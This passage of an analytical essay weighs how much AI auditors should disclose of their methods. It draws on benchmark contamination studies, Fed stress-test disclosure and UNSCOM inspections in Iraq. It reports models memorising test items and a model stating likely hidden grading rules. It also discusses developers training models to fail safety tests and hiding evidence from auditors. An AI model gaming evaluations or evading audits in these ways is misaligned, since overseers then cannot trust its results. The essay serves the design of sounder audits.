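The two faults make each other worse. To pass one task, a model had to add a setting with a particular name that the instructions didn't give. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 inferred the name from what it recalled of the software's release notes. An honest programmer would probably fail such a task, so memory helps more on a badly written check than on a good one. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly measured exposure and stopped reporting them, but it didn't estimate how many points exposure added.

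OpenAI's choice of replacement shows why the four questions include the cost of a new test. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs that models had memorized the tasks. It then audited that set too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Scale AI's annotators likewise had to write 2,108 problems to produce a careful arithmetic set of 1,205. An auditor who budgets only for writing new items will underestimate the cost of replacing leaked ones, because some of the new items will be unusable.

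A newer study, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), tested four base models (models before their final training as assistants) and found much stronger evidence of exposure. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and then a test question, and let it keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test with their official solutions, in one case including a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9%.

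The researchers then recalculated the scores with every reproduced question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The recalculation overstates the inflation, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, dropped from 100% to under 4%, and its real ability is very likely somewhere in between.

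*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports finished models doing worse on altered versions of familiar tasks. On 89 programming tasks with changed requirements or starting code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are harder to interpret than the arithmetic results because the altered tasks may also be more difficult.

In another test, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated likely hidden grading rules on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them. Its predecessor did so on 1. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model to list its instructions for a musical task, and it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden checks used. But standard vocal ranges appear in many textbooks, so that example alone could be a good guess.

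### Keeping part of the test private

Test questions are hard to keep from developers because they have to reach the model somehow. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, deals with this by dividing its tasks into three sets. Anyone can download the public tasks and practise on them. ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models, which exposes the tasks to the companies running those models. It keeps the private tasks for a contest in which entrants hand over their programs and the organisers run them without an internet connection.

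The separate label lets readers see that a set that has passed through several companies' servers is less secret than one that hasn't. Zhang and colleagues accepted the same exposure when they sent their arithmetic problems to commercial models, and they held back a few spare problems in case the rest leaked. The fully private test gives the strictest protection, but it can only be run on programs that their makers are willing to hand over, and developers seldom hand over their most capable models.

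In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme to test developers' models on data they don't see. NIST invites researchers to contribute an unpublished dataset with a task, and developers to submit models (*AI Technology Evaluation* overview, NIST, 2026). It runs the tests and publishes each model's name, the task, the measure, the score and its uncertainty. According to its *FAQs*, NIST will protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material that isn't secret.

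In the table's terms, NIST discloses the criteria and withholds the question set. The programme is voluntary and started with three tests (on quantum dots, genomic data and events in video) and results from one model. NIST hopes to eventually include hundreds of tasks. For now, it warns that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to others.

Secrecy also leaves other routes to contamination open. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the precautions that fail to stop it, and concludes that a private test set prevents only direct exposure to the questions. A model's training data may include the published case reports that an expert used to write the questions. For forecasting questions, the training data may already include the outcome. A model can also learn the general pattern of a test, or look up the answers while taking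 it.

Each route needs its own remedy. The auditor can write questions that combine several sources and ask for forecasts only about events that haven't happened yet. Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details shows whether a model depends on a pattern. Isolating the model and reading its transcripts helps to catch lookups. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders apply the scheme to 41 evaluation documents, and none dealt with all of the routes. The coders often disagreed about the details, so the scheme is more useful as a checklist than for grading other people's reports.

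### From capability scores to safety findings

Nearly all of this evidence concerns tests on which the developer wants a high score. Auditors also often run tests on which the developer wants a low score, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. If the questions and correct answers from such a test leak into the training data, the model may look more dangerous than it is. To make the model look safer, the developer would have to train it to fail or refuse those questions. None of the experiments above measured how easily that works, or whether the model would then also fail fresh questions. The 3 to 11 points in *LeakScale* therefore can't be used to predict the size, or even the direction, of the effect on a safety test.

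Tests of behaviour, such as a scenario in which a model could sabotage its user's code, have no answer key to recite. Training on the scenario may teach the model to recognise it, or may make the model less inclined to sabotage anything, and only the first counts as gaming. Official guidance on these tests is also thinner. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination, but it deals largely with capability tests and excludes attacks on safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave.

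The harm also depends on how the material is disclosed. In these studies, the questions were mostly on the open internet, or the researchers put them straight into the training data. An auditor who shows ten transcripts to four named members of a safety team, under contract, exposes much less. The fixed question set's bad rating is justified when the training staff can see the questions, but the experiments did not measure how much harm such a limited disclosure does.

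An auditor could collect that evidence during its ordinary work. It would write safety scenarios in matched pairs and show the developer one scenario from each pair, chosen at random. It would then test the next model on both. A difference between the results on the disclosed and undisclosed scenarios would indicate how much disclosure had distorted the result. The comparison would still not detect a model that recognises both scenarios in a pair as tests.

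## Weighing disclosure against secrecy

An auditor may want to disclose even a fragile part of its method if the developer would gain enough from it. To judge whether the gain is large enough, the auditor can estimate what the disclosure will cost in later audits. Disclosure pays if

B > n × v × (d − d′) × H

B is the benefit of disclosing, such as a better repair, better compliance or a fairer hearing for the developer. The number of later audits that would use the same method is n, and v is the chance that the developer has a serious violation in each of them. The probability that the method detects such a violation is d if the method stays secret and d′ if the developer knows it. H is the harm of missing one such violation, in the same units as B.

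Suppose, for illustration, that the auditor expects four more audits, with a 10% chance of a violation in each. The secret method would catch 60% of violations and the disclosed one 30%, and each miss does 100 units of harm. Disclosure adds 4 × 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.3) × 100 = 12 units of expected harm, so it is worthwhile if the developer's repair and the other benefits outweigh those 12 units.

But the auditor can replace a weakened method. If it can build an equally good one for 5, the loss from disclosure is at most 5, however much harm a miss would do. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes.

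| Change to the example | Loss if the auditor keeps the old method | Lowest loss if a replacement costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 |
| Only one later audit | 3 | 3 |
| A miss does 1,000 units of harm | 120 | 5 |
| The method would have weakened to 40% anyway | 4 | 4 |
| The replacement is ready only for the second later audit | 12 | 8 |
| The replacement catches 50% of violations, not 60% | 12 | 9 |

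An auditor who worries about catastrophic harm should therefore focus on making its methods replaceable, because if it relies on secrecy alone, it could still suffer the whole loss when a method leaks. The fourth row also matters, because a method may lose much of its power once the developer's servers record every prompt, whether or not the auditor explains the method. In that case, the auditor should count only the additional loss from disclosure. Wisner's disclosure of the photograph probably caused little loss by this measure, since Washington could have done little with a warning.

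Disclosure can also make violations rarer. In the example, an auditor who stays silent expects to miss 4 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.16 violations, a loss of 16. If disclosure helps the developer fix the cause and the chance of a violation falls from 10% to 4%, the auditor expects to miss 4 × 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.112, a loss of 11.2. Disclosure is then worthwhile even though it halves the detection rate and brings no other benefit. It breaks even if the chance falls to about 5.7%. In the rule, this reduction in loss belongs in B. But the auditor will struggle to confirm it, because a weaker test also finds fewer violations when nothing has improved.

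### What auditors know about the inputs

The auditor can usually get n from the release schedule. It can estimate d by planting faults in a model and counting how many its staff find, as the organisers of the sandbagging exercise did. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones, however. There seem to be no published estimates of v, d′ or H for AI audits, or of how much B a developer gets from learning the method. The contamination experiments show that scores rise after exposure, but not how many violations an auditor would then miss.

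So the rule can't settle a close case, and is more useful for finding out what two people disagree about. A developer who says disclosure is harmless may think that d′ is close to d, or that its models rarely have violations. The auditor can test the first claim by telling a separate team the method and asking it to hide a planted fault. The second claim is much harder to test, and the auditor shouldn't take the developer's word for it.

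The rule also assumes that the developer's conduct is fixed, apart from the repair. But a developer that doesn't know what the auditor will check may behave more carefully, or may give up useful work for fear of failing. Economists have studied both effects.

### Lazear on speeding drivers

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear asks when teachers should tell students what an exam will cover, using police and speeding drivers as the model. The police can watch only part of the road, and they can either announce which part or keep it secret.

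Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and the fine for speeding is $300. If the locations are secret, a driver who speeds on any one mile has a 10% chance of a fine, so speeding on that mile costs $30 on average. A driver who values speeding at $20 a mile will obey the limit everywhere. If the police announce their locations, the same driver slows down for the 10 watched miles and speeds on the other 90.

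But secret police don't deter a driver who values speeding at $50 a mile, because $50 is more than $30. If the police announce their locations, this driver at least slows down on the 10 watched miles. An earlier version, Lazear (2004), *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, concludes that secrecy is better when there are many police or the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding. By the same logic, students who find learning hard learn more if they know what is on the exam.

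This implies that a weak auditor has more reason to announce its targets than a strong one. If an auditor has six staff and no power to fine anyone, and the developer is under pressure to release, secrecy won't make the developer much more careful overall. The auditor may do better to announce the two or three practices that matter most and check those thoroughly. A regulator with many inspectors and large penalties can keep its targets secret and get compliance in every area.

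Some evidence from schools suggests that people concentrate on what they expect a test to cover. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014), a study of American state tests, found that students did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of earlier tests. The researchers took this as a sign that teachers had aimed their lessons at the predictable topics.

Lazear's drivers, however, can't fake compliance. A driver who slows down in front of the police has slowed down on that stretch of road, whereas a model that has memorised 300 test questions may be no safer when the same questions come up in ordinary use. The argument for announcing therefore applies to criteria and broad targets, such as whether monitoring stays on, but not to the questions themselves.

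### Ederer, Holden and Meyer on secret weights

An auditor can announce everything it will measure and still keep secret how much each result will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) analyse this kind of secrecy in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. Their starting examples of gaming include hospitals that avoid sick patients to improve their report cards, and American law schools that cut the number of full-time students to raise the median test score in a published ranking.

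In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and only the worker knows which one is easier for them. The employer wants a reasonable amount of both, and pays according to a weighted sum of the results. If the worker knows the weights, each type of worker puts too much effort into the easier task, and the employer cannot get every type to put effort into both, even by offering a choice of contracts.

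The remedy is for the employer to commit in advance to one of two formulas, chosen by coin toss, and not tell the worker which until the work is done. One formula might give the first task 80% of the weight and the second 20%, and the other the reverse. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of both tasks, in case the coin lands the wrong way. A worker who doesn't mind risk cares only about the average weights, which are easy to calculate, and will still favour the easy task.

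Secrecy makes the worker's pay less certain, so the employer has to pay more to keep the worker. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to do both, or if the employer doesn't much need both. They also find that the coin toss beats every transparent contract under other conditions, for example if the worker only slightly prefers one task, or if the worker is very risk-averse and the employer can measure performance accurately.

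Some of this carries over to AI audits. A developer usually knows better than the auditor whether it would be easier to make its model refuse dangerous requests or to stop it from hiding its own mistakes. The public needs both, since doing well on one doesn't make up for a disaster on the other. The assumption of risk aversion is more doubtful. A developer whose whole release depends on one audit has good reason to fear an unlucky weighting, but if it can ask for another audit next month, secret weights would achieve little. They might also discourage companies from volunteering for audits, just as an employer who keeps the weights secret has to pay the worker more.

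One practical advantage of the coin toss is that it keeps only the weights secret, and the auditor can easily draw new ones. The developer can know every criterion and procedure in advance, and can see afterwards exactly how the auditor calculated the result.

### Leitner and Williams on bank stress tests

Secrecy can also make an audited company too cautious. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) asked whether bank regulators should reveal the models behind their stress tests, which estimate how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical crisis. In their analysis, disclosure leads banks to game the tests, but secrecy can stop them from making investments that society would want.

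Leitner and Williams's 2020 draft sets out the argument with one bank and two assets. A bank that holds the safe asset always passes the test. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but the regulator wants the bank to hold it only if the asset would keep enough of its value in a crisis. The bank knows that value exactly, while the regulator's model gives only a noisy estimate. A bank that holds the risky asset passes if the estimate is above a pass mark. If the bank fails, it must switch to the safe asset and bear an additional cost.

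If the regulator reveals a passing estimate, the bank buys the risky asset even when it knows the estimate is too optimistic. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to work out its chances from what it knows about the asset. It invests only if

p × u − (1 − p) × c ≥ 0

where p is the chance of passing, u the bank's gain from investing and c the cost of failing. With a gain of 2 and a cost of 8, the bank needs at least an 80% chance of passing. A bank that knows its asset is bad will expect to fail and stay away, which is what the regulator wants. But a bank with a good asset and a 70% chance of passing will stay away as well.

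Leitner and Williams show that a regulator who can set the pass mark freely does better with complete secrecy than with full disclosure, because secrecy prevents gaming and an easier test makes banks less timid. Partial disclosure can be better still, for instance when banks have a large appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital isn't very costly. Full disclosure can beat secrecy if the pass mark is fixed or if one pass mark must apply to very different banks.

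AI auditors will often be in that last position. An auditor who checks a developer's published safety claim can't lower the standard because the developer is nervous, and nobody would want a lower standard when the test is whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. The same standard may also have to apply to a large company that can withstand a failed audit and a small one that can't. So the finding that secrecy always beats full disclosure doesn't apply to most AI audits.

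When a fixed standard makes companies too timid, the model suggests a useful compromise. The regulator can name the assets that score worst in its own model and say nothing about the rest. An AI auditor could similarly announce that it will fail any developer that runs agents with monitoring switched off, without saying how it will judge borderline monitoring. The developer then knows how to avoid the worst result but still has to use its own judgement in borderline cases.

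All of this assumes that the bank knows more about its assets than the regulator does. Secrecy works by making the bank act on that knowledge. A developer often doesn't know whether its AI model is hiding something, and then it has much less knowledge to act on. The banking model also covers only a single test, and leaves out the repairs and retests that matter most to an AI auditor.

### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

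The US Federal Reserve tests large banks every year against a hypothetical severe recession, and since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital each bank must hold. Until 2018, the Fed gave only a broad description of its models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). In 2019 it began to reveal more about certain equations and key variables and to show how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it kept the full models secret. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, had warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks take risks wherever the models measured them badly.

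In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish its stress-test models in full. A staff memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), lists each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, and the alternatives staff considered. The Fed would also invite comments on the recession scenario every year, and before making any material change to a model. A change would count as material if, for example, it moved any bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points.

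Fairness was a large part of the case for publication. Michelle Bowman (2025), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* of limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of any meaningful appeals process. She also said the Fed had acted only because a lawsuit had become inevitable, so its decision is weak evidence that it had weighed the drawbacks and found disclosure better. Governor Christopher Waller (2025) supported the proposals in a statement of the same title and expected outside feedback to improve the models. Aiken and colleagues added that banks could plan better if they knew how a new line of business would affect their capital requirement, and that investors could judge the banks better.

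Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposals. In Barr (2025), *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risk the published models understate, and would make their balance sheets look safer for the test or buy temporary protection. He also thought banks would probably invest less in their own risk management and focus on doing well under the Fed's models. If they all did so, they might crowd into the same assets and get into trouble together.

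Two of his objections apply to almost any audit. Banks would object to the parts of a model that raised their requirements and keep quiet about the parts that were too lenient, so the model would get weaker with each round of comments. An AI developer that sees an auditor's method has the same reason to report only the false alarms. The auditor should therefore ask people with no stake in a good result to look for problems the method misses.

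Barr also pointed out that the Fed couldn't take the models back if disclosure turned out badly, and argued that it should have asked for comments on whether to disclose them before doing so. An auditor that discloses too little can disclose more the next year, but it can't undo a disclosure, which is a good reason to start with a small one when the harms are unknown.

He also complained that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not estimate how much that would lower capital. The Fed had run these tests for over a decade and had detailed data on every bank. If it published its models without an estimate of d′, AI auditors shouldn't expect to find one quickly.

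The proposal also changed the models it published, so if banks look healthier in a few years, it will be hard to tell how much comes from banks gaming the disclosed models and how much from the models being softer. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 and 2025 tests, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected a change to its revenue model to offset much of this, and the Federal Reserve (2025) estimated that overall requirements would not change materially. Barr doubted that the offset would last.

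### What had happened by October 2026

The disclosure process had a drawback even before gaming could affect requirements, because it delayed updates to banks' capital buffers. In February 2026, the Fed set the scenario for that year's test but kept the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that took the public's comments into account. The Federal Reserve (2026) presented the delay as a chance to correct any faults in the models first. Barr dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) and said that the stagnation he had feared was already occurring, because banks' requirements would no longer reflect their latest risks.

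The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September. The vote was 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr dissenting again. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, the rules closely follow the 2025 proposals and settle which models the Fed will use in the 2027 test. From 2028, the Fed will average each bank's two latest results, and it expects the changes together to halve the yearly swings in requirements. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and only the one that causes the larger loss will count. This should make it harder to prepare for one particular shock.

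The first capital requirements based on the new models are due in 2027, so there are no results yet to show whether he was right about gaming. But the Fed has given up the easiest defence in the decision rule, which is to replace a disclosed method and keep the replacement secret. It has committed to publishing every material change before using it. Its n is also large, because it tests the same banks every year. Under the rule, the benefits of disclosure have to be very large to justify this commitment.

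The Fed's stress test sets a binding requirement, so a bank that has to hold billions more in capital has a strong claim to know how the Fed arrived at the figure. Some critics would change the test's purpose, which would weaken that claim. Barr had suggested separating capital levels from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants the Fed to use stress tests as a flexible way to find weaknesses, 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

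AI auditors can make the same separation more easily, because most of their tests don't yet have legal force. If a developer must pass a test before releasing a model, it should know the standard and get enough of the evidence to contest a failure. If the auditor is only looking for problems that nobody has thought of, it owes the developer much less explanation in advance. If an exploratory test reveals something serious, the auditor can still follow up with a formal one.

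### When fear of gaming is an excuse

An auditor has its own reasons to prefer secrecy. Its test may be sloppy or raise many false alarms, or the auditor may want to sell the same test to the next client. *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) makes this argument about organisations that use algorithms to judge people, such as job or loan applicants. These organisations are supposed to serve the public, but they also have their own interests. When they warn that applicants will "game the system", they may be sincere, or they may be trying to avoid scrutiny.

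One of their examples is New York City's school admissions lottery. Officials have justified keeping parts of the matching process from parents partly on the ground that parents would game it. Cofone and Strandburg want such claims to be open to rebuttal. They argue that a disclosure seriously increases the risk of gaming only when four conditions all hold:

- The test is a loose enough stand-in for the thing it is meant to measure.
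- The disclosure concerns something that the person under assessment can change.
- Changing it costs less than the person would gain.
- The change improves the result without improving the thing itself.

These conditions overlap with the first two questions for sorting an audit's methods, but Cofone and Strandburg add error rates as a trigger for further disclosure. An organisation can publish how often its test is wrong, and for whom, without telling anyone how to beat it. If the errors are frequent or lopsided, it has to explain itself and may have to disclose more, perhaps only to a regulator. In the sandbagging case, the auditor could keep its tasks secret but report how often harmless models show the same jump in score.

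Cofone and Strandburg don't estimate how often claims about gaming are self-serving, so their argument supports asking an auditor for reasons but not presuming bad faith. The Fed's dispute shows how hard it is to judge motives from outside. Tarullo and Barr had no bank's profits to protect when they warned of gaming, but a regulator with secret models also faces fewer awkward questions. Their predictions need checking on the merits, whatever their motives were.

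AI developers also meet the four conditions more often than job applicants do. An applicant can't change their age or criminal record, and Cofone and Strandburg rightly count such features as safe to disclose. But a developer can retrain almost any behaviour of a model and, once it has the test, run it thousands of times to see what works. An auditor can usually show that all four conditions hold for test items and probes, but will find this much harder for its criteria, sampling rule or false alarm rate.

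Error rates are also harder to produce for audits. The auditor can count false alarms by testing models it has good reason to think harmless. It can't count the violations it missed in real models, because it doesn't know about them, so it has to rely on planted faults. A published error rate may therefore make a test look better than it is, particularly if the auditor chose the faults.

Disclosure doesn't always make a test less accurate, even when people respond strategically. Cofone and Strandburg cite work by Qiaochu Wang and colleagues, who found that making an algorithm transparent may increase its predictive power even when gaming takes little effort. They also cite a study of Uber drivers who organised online to exploit the company's system. Uber identified some loopholes and kept updating the system to make it harder to game. This replacement strategy, described in the decision rule,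 depends on changing the system faster than the drivers can learn it.

An auditor that wants to withhold part of its method should therefore write down, before the audit, which of the four conditions apply to that part and what it would take to replace it. If it can't, it should disclose that part. Even if it can, someone independent of the auditor and the developer needs to be able to read and test the reasons, because the developer would otherwise have to take them on trust.

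## Before the audit: publishing the rules and withholding the targets

A developer has to know something about an audit before it begins, if only to sign the contract and arrange access. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq faced the same problem from 1991. They gave the Iraqi government a written list of everything they were entitled to do, but didn't reveal which sites they would inspect until they reached the gate. AI auditors can also disclose their rules and withhold their targets, but they won't have the powers the inspectors relied on.

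### What the inspectors told Iraq

Resolution 687, which the UN Security Council passed in April 1991 after the Gulf War, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) leading on the nuclear side. The resolution didn't specify what inspectors could do, so on 6 May UN officials sent Iraq a proposed exchange of letters to define the inspectors' powers. Iraq rejected the proposal as an infringement of its sovereignty, then signed on 14 May under an implicit threat of renewed war (Tucker 1996, *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*).

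The letters allowed inspectors to visit any site in Iraq without notice, whether or not Iraq had declared it, and Iraq had no right to refuse. Inspectors could also take documents and photographs, interview people, collect samples, install cameras and fly over the country. The Council on Foreign Relations says they needed no prior approval for any of this. Iraq therefore knew every procedure it might face, but not which of its many thousands of buildings the inspectors would choose.

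The written rules still left room for argument. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, criticizes the original mandate as vague. The mandate let inspectors go anywhere at any time but also told them to respect Iraq's sovereignty, and Iraq used that to contest visits to "sensitive sites". The forms on which Iraq declared its equipment also asked about items "capable of being modified", and neither the Iraqis nor the inspectors were sure what that covered.

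Vague rules helped Iraq most at the gates of inspection sites, where it could delay inspectors by arguing. A contract that promises an AI auditor "reasonable access" has the same weakness. Publishing exact rules reveals little that a developer could exploit, and it settles most arguments before anyone has a reason to stall.

### A no-notice inspection, step by step

Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, describes a typical surprise visit. Analysts in New York chose the site by comparing earlier inspection results with outside intelligence and the records of companies that had sold equipment to Iraq. The team gathered in Bahrain to train and plan, then flew to Iraq. In Baghdad, the chief inspector met officials from the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi body that dealt with the UN, and explained the mission's purpose. Iraq could therefore tell roughly what the team was interested in,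 but not where it would go.

Before setting out, the inspectors studied a detailed map of the site drawn from aerial photographs. Iraqi escorts accompanied every visit, so the team took a roundabout route to hide the destination from them for as long as possible. On arrival, the inspectors told the workers not to leave, and helicopters hovered over the perimeter to catch anyone removing equipment. The team then walked through the site and questioned the staff. At some chemical and biological plants, it also took samples back to Baghdad for analysis.

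Some of the preparations gave Iraq clues. The inspectors needed a helicopter for sites far from Baghdad, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice to stand down its air defences. The inspectors tried to hide their destination by reserving a large block of airspace. But if Iraq had only one secret facility in that block, it could guess where they were going.

An AI auditor that asks for access to one obscure internal system gives the developer the same kind of clue. It would do better to arrange access to twenty systems at the start and examine four of them.

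Some parts of an inspection also need notice. UNMOVIC sometimes announced interviews in advance so that the right people would be there. An AI auditor can likewise tell a developer to keep a week free for interviews without saying which people it will speak to.

### The calutrons at Fallujah

The nuclear inspections began well. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research centre, Iraqi technicians helped the inspectors with their measurements, according to IAEA (1992). The technicians also readily showed the inspectors where Iraq had buried its enriched uranium during the bombing. The IAEA already knew about this uranium, though, and Iraq was much less helpful with equipment it had not declared.

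The second nuclear inspection ran from 22 June to 3 July 1991 with a team of 18, according to a United Nations report. An informant had helped the inspectors identify some large saucer-shaped objects that had puzzled American analysts. They were magnets from calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by separating its isotopes by weight. The technology dated from the 1940s, and Tucker says almost no American photo analysts knew it.

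Iraq trucked several calutrons from Tuwaitha to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib. The inspectors saw them on the way, but the Iraqis kept the team out of the barracks. According to a United Nations record of the debate, a speaker in the Security Council complained that the team had even had to step aside for heavy moving equipment. Iraq let the inspectors in only after spending several days clearing the site.

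With help from American satellites, UNSCOM traced the trucks to a military transport depot in Fallujah and told the team over a secure link. On 28 June the acting chief inspector, David Kay, arrived at the depot and only then notified the Iraqis of the inspection, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. They refused to let him in. But the inspectors saw and photographed the loaded trucks, according to *UN Report* (1991), a bulletin of the same day. When the trucks drove out, the team followed, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over the inspectors' heads. Inspectors later confiscated and destroyed the equipment.

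The inspectors had the same legal rights at both sites. Iraq had days to clear up at Abu Ghraib but no warning at Fallujah, where it was caught on camera moving the magnets by road to hide them. Tucker concludes that short notice makes a violator hurry and leave evidence behind. That seems right, but surprise worked at Fallujah only because UNSCOM knew where to go.

An AI developer can hide evidence far more easily than Iraq could hide magnets 4.5 metres across, because deleting a file takes seconds. Arriving unannounced won't help much if an engineer can alter the logs while the auditor is asking for a password. The auditor needs an equivalent of the hovering helicopters, such as a requirement that the developer preserve the logs of every system in scope from the day the contract starts, with copies that the developer's staff can't change. The auditor can then name its targets without giving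 anyone much chance to remove the evidence.

### How Iraq studied the inspectors

The UN learned a great deal about Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes from its first surprise inspections. After 1992, according to Tucker, inspectors repeatedly found nothing at suspected sites, partly because of Iraqi spying. Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, listened in on their radios and tapped their telephones. Inspectors would reach a site where they expected evidence and discover that someone had carefully cleaned it.

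Iraq also had agents among the UN's staff. General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995 and met Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM. Tucker cites a German magazine's account that Kamel recognised Ekeus's interpreter as a spy he had placed in UNSCOM himself.

Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman from 1993 to 2000, believed that Iraq wanted above all "to understand how we operated". He said in an interview that Iraq kept detailed profiles of the inspectors and their expertise, and tracked their travel long before they arrived (Silverman, 2002, *Former U.N. Weapons Inspectors Describe Iraq's Concealment Tactics*). His colleague Richard Spertzel recalled an Iraqi official asking a new inspector, who had moved between Salt Lake City and Minneapolis a few days earlier, how far it was from one to the other.

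The official was probably trying to unnerve her, but the profiles also had a practical use. If Iraq knew a fermentation specialist was coming, it could guess what the team would look for. An AI developer could make similar guesses without spying. If an auditor who has published only on biological weapons asks to work on site, the staff will know which tests to expect. An auditing organization can hide its focus by sending teams with mixed specialties, or by keeping the same specialists on site all year.

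Phillips (2002), in *Disarming Iraq*, cites a panel of former inspectors who concluded that only about six of UNSCOM's 260 inspections really surprised Iraq. But Phillips was arguing, shortly before the 2003 war, that inspections could not disarm Iraq, and he doesn't explain how the panel decided whether Iraq was surprised. If the panel counted every fruitless inspection as one Iraq had expected, the figure would be very weak evidence.

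Inspectors may also have found nothing because nothing was there. UNMOVIC reported in 2007 that Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its own weapons and that its chemical weapons production ended in 1991. Tucker could not have known this in 1996. But Iraq did conceal its biological weapons programme until 1995, and it hid a large store of weapons documents on a chicken farm. So Iraq probably cleared some of the clean sites because it knew the inspectors were coming, and others had probably never held anything.

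An AI auditor who finds nothing will face the same doubt, and should plan how to resolve it. UNMOVIC mentions that its cameras sometimes showed Iraqi staff preparing for an inspection. An AI auditor could look for similar preparation in the developer's records. Suppose the auditor has secretly chosen to inspect four areas out of twenty. If, in the week before the visit, staff delete files or change settings much more often in those four areas than in the other sixteen, the list has probably leaked.

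### What the inspectors changed

UNSCOM took a long time to respond, which Tucker attributes partly to the UN's culture of sharing information freely. Eventually the inspectors set up secure rooms in Baghdad and New York, used call signs instead of names on the radio, and restricted who could read inspection reports. UNMOVIC describes searching for hidden microphones, encrypting links to New York, and having messengers carry the most sensitive material by hand. The inspectors also stopped telling Iraq everything they knew, because Iraq had been tailoring its declarations to match what it was told.

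UNMOVIC accepted that a few countries could probably break its encryption. It cared mainly about keeping its plans from Iraq, so it didn't pay for a system that might have kept everyone out. An AI auditor should likewise worry first about the company it is auditing, which may own the auditor's equipment. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, works on company hardware. A list of targets is safest on paper or on a device the developer has never administered.

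Secrecy between teams also caused problems. UNSCOM's teams told each other so little that two of them sometimes arrived at the same site at the same time. At other times, a team thought it had found a new site that colleagues were already inspecting regularly. UNMOVIC had one division plan all inspections, but it wasn't in Iraq long enough to find out how well this would work. Anthropic and OpenAI each now have several outside evaluators, who could have the same problems unless one trusted person sees all their plans.

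UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 2002 and March 2003. One of its reports from early 2003, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, states that it had given no notice of any inspection and that Iraq had almost always granted access promptly. The inspectors saw no convincing evidence that Iraq had known they were coming. Phillips had predicted that UNMOVIC's plans were sure to leak, and the White House alleged before the war that the National Monitoring Directorate was tipping off sites. The inspectors' reports don't support either claim, although a successful leak might have left no trace.

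### Powers that AI auditors won't have

The inspectors' powers came from a military defeat. Tucker calls them far more intrusive than anything a country would agree to in a negotiation, and UNMOVIC doubts that any later inspectors will get the same powers.

Even these powers didn't guarantee quick entry. In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of its Agriculture Ministry for 17 days, and gave way only when the Security Council threatened military action. In March 1996 a team waited 18 hours outside another ministry. Duelfer admitted afterwards that any incriminating documents inside were probably gone.

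Iraq also bargained for more warning. The Congressional Research Service (2003) mentions a 1996 side agreement that covered advance notice of inspections at defence and security sites. Phillips describes a February 1998 deal under which diplomats would escort inspectors to eight presidential sites, and Iraq would get notice. These agreements weakened the right to arrive unannounced at the sites where Iraq most wanted to keep inspectors out.

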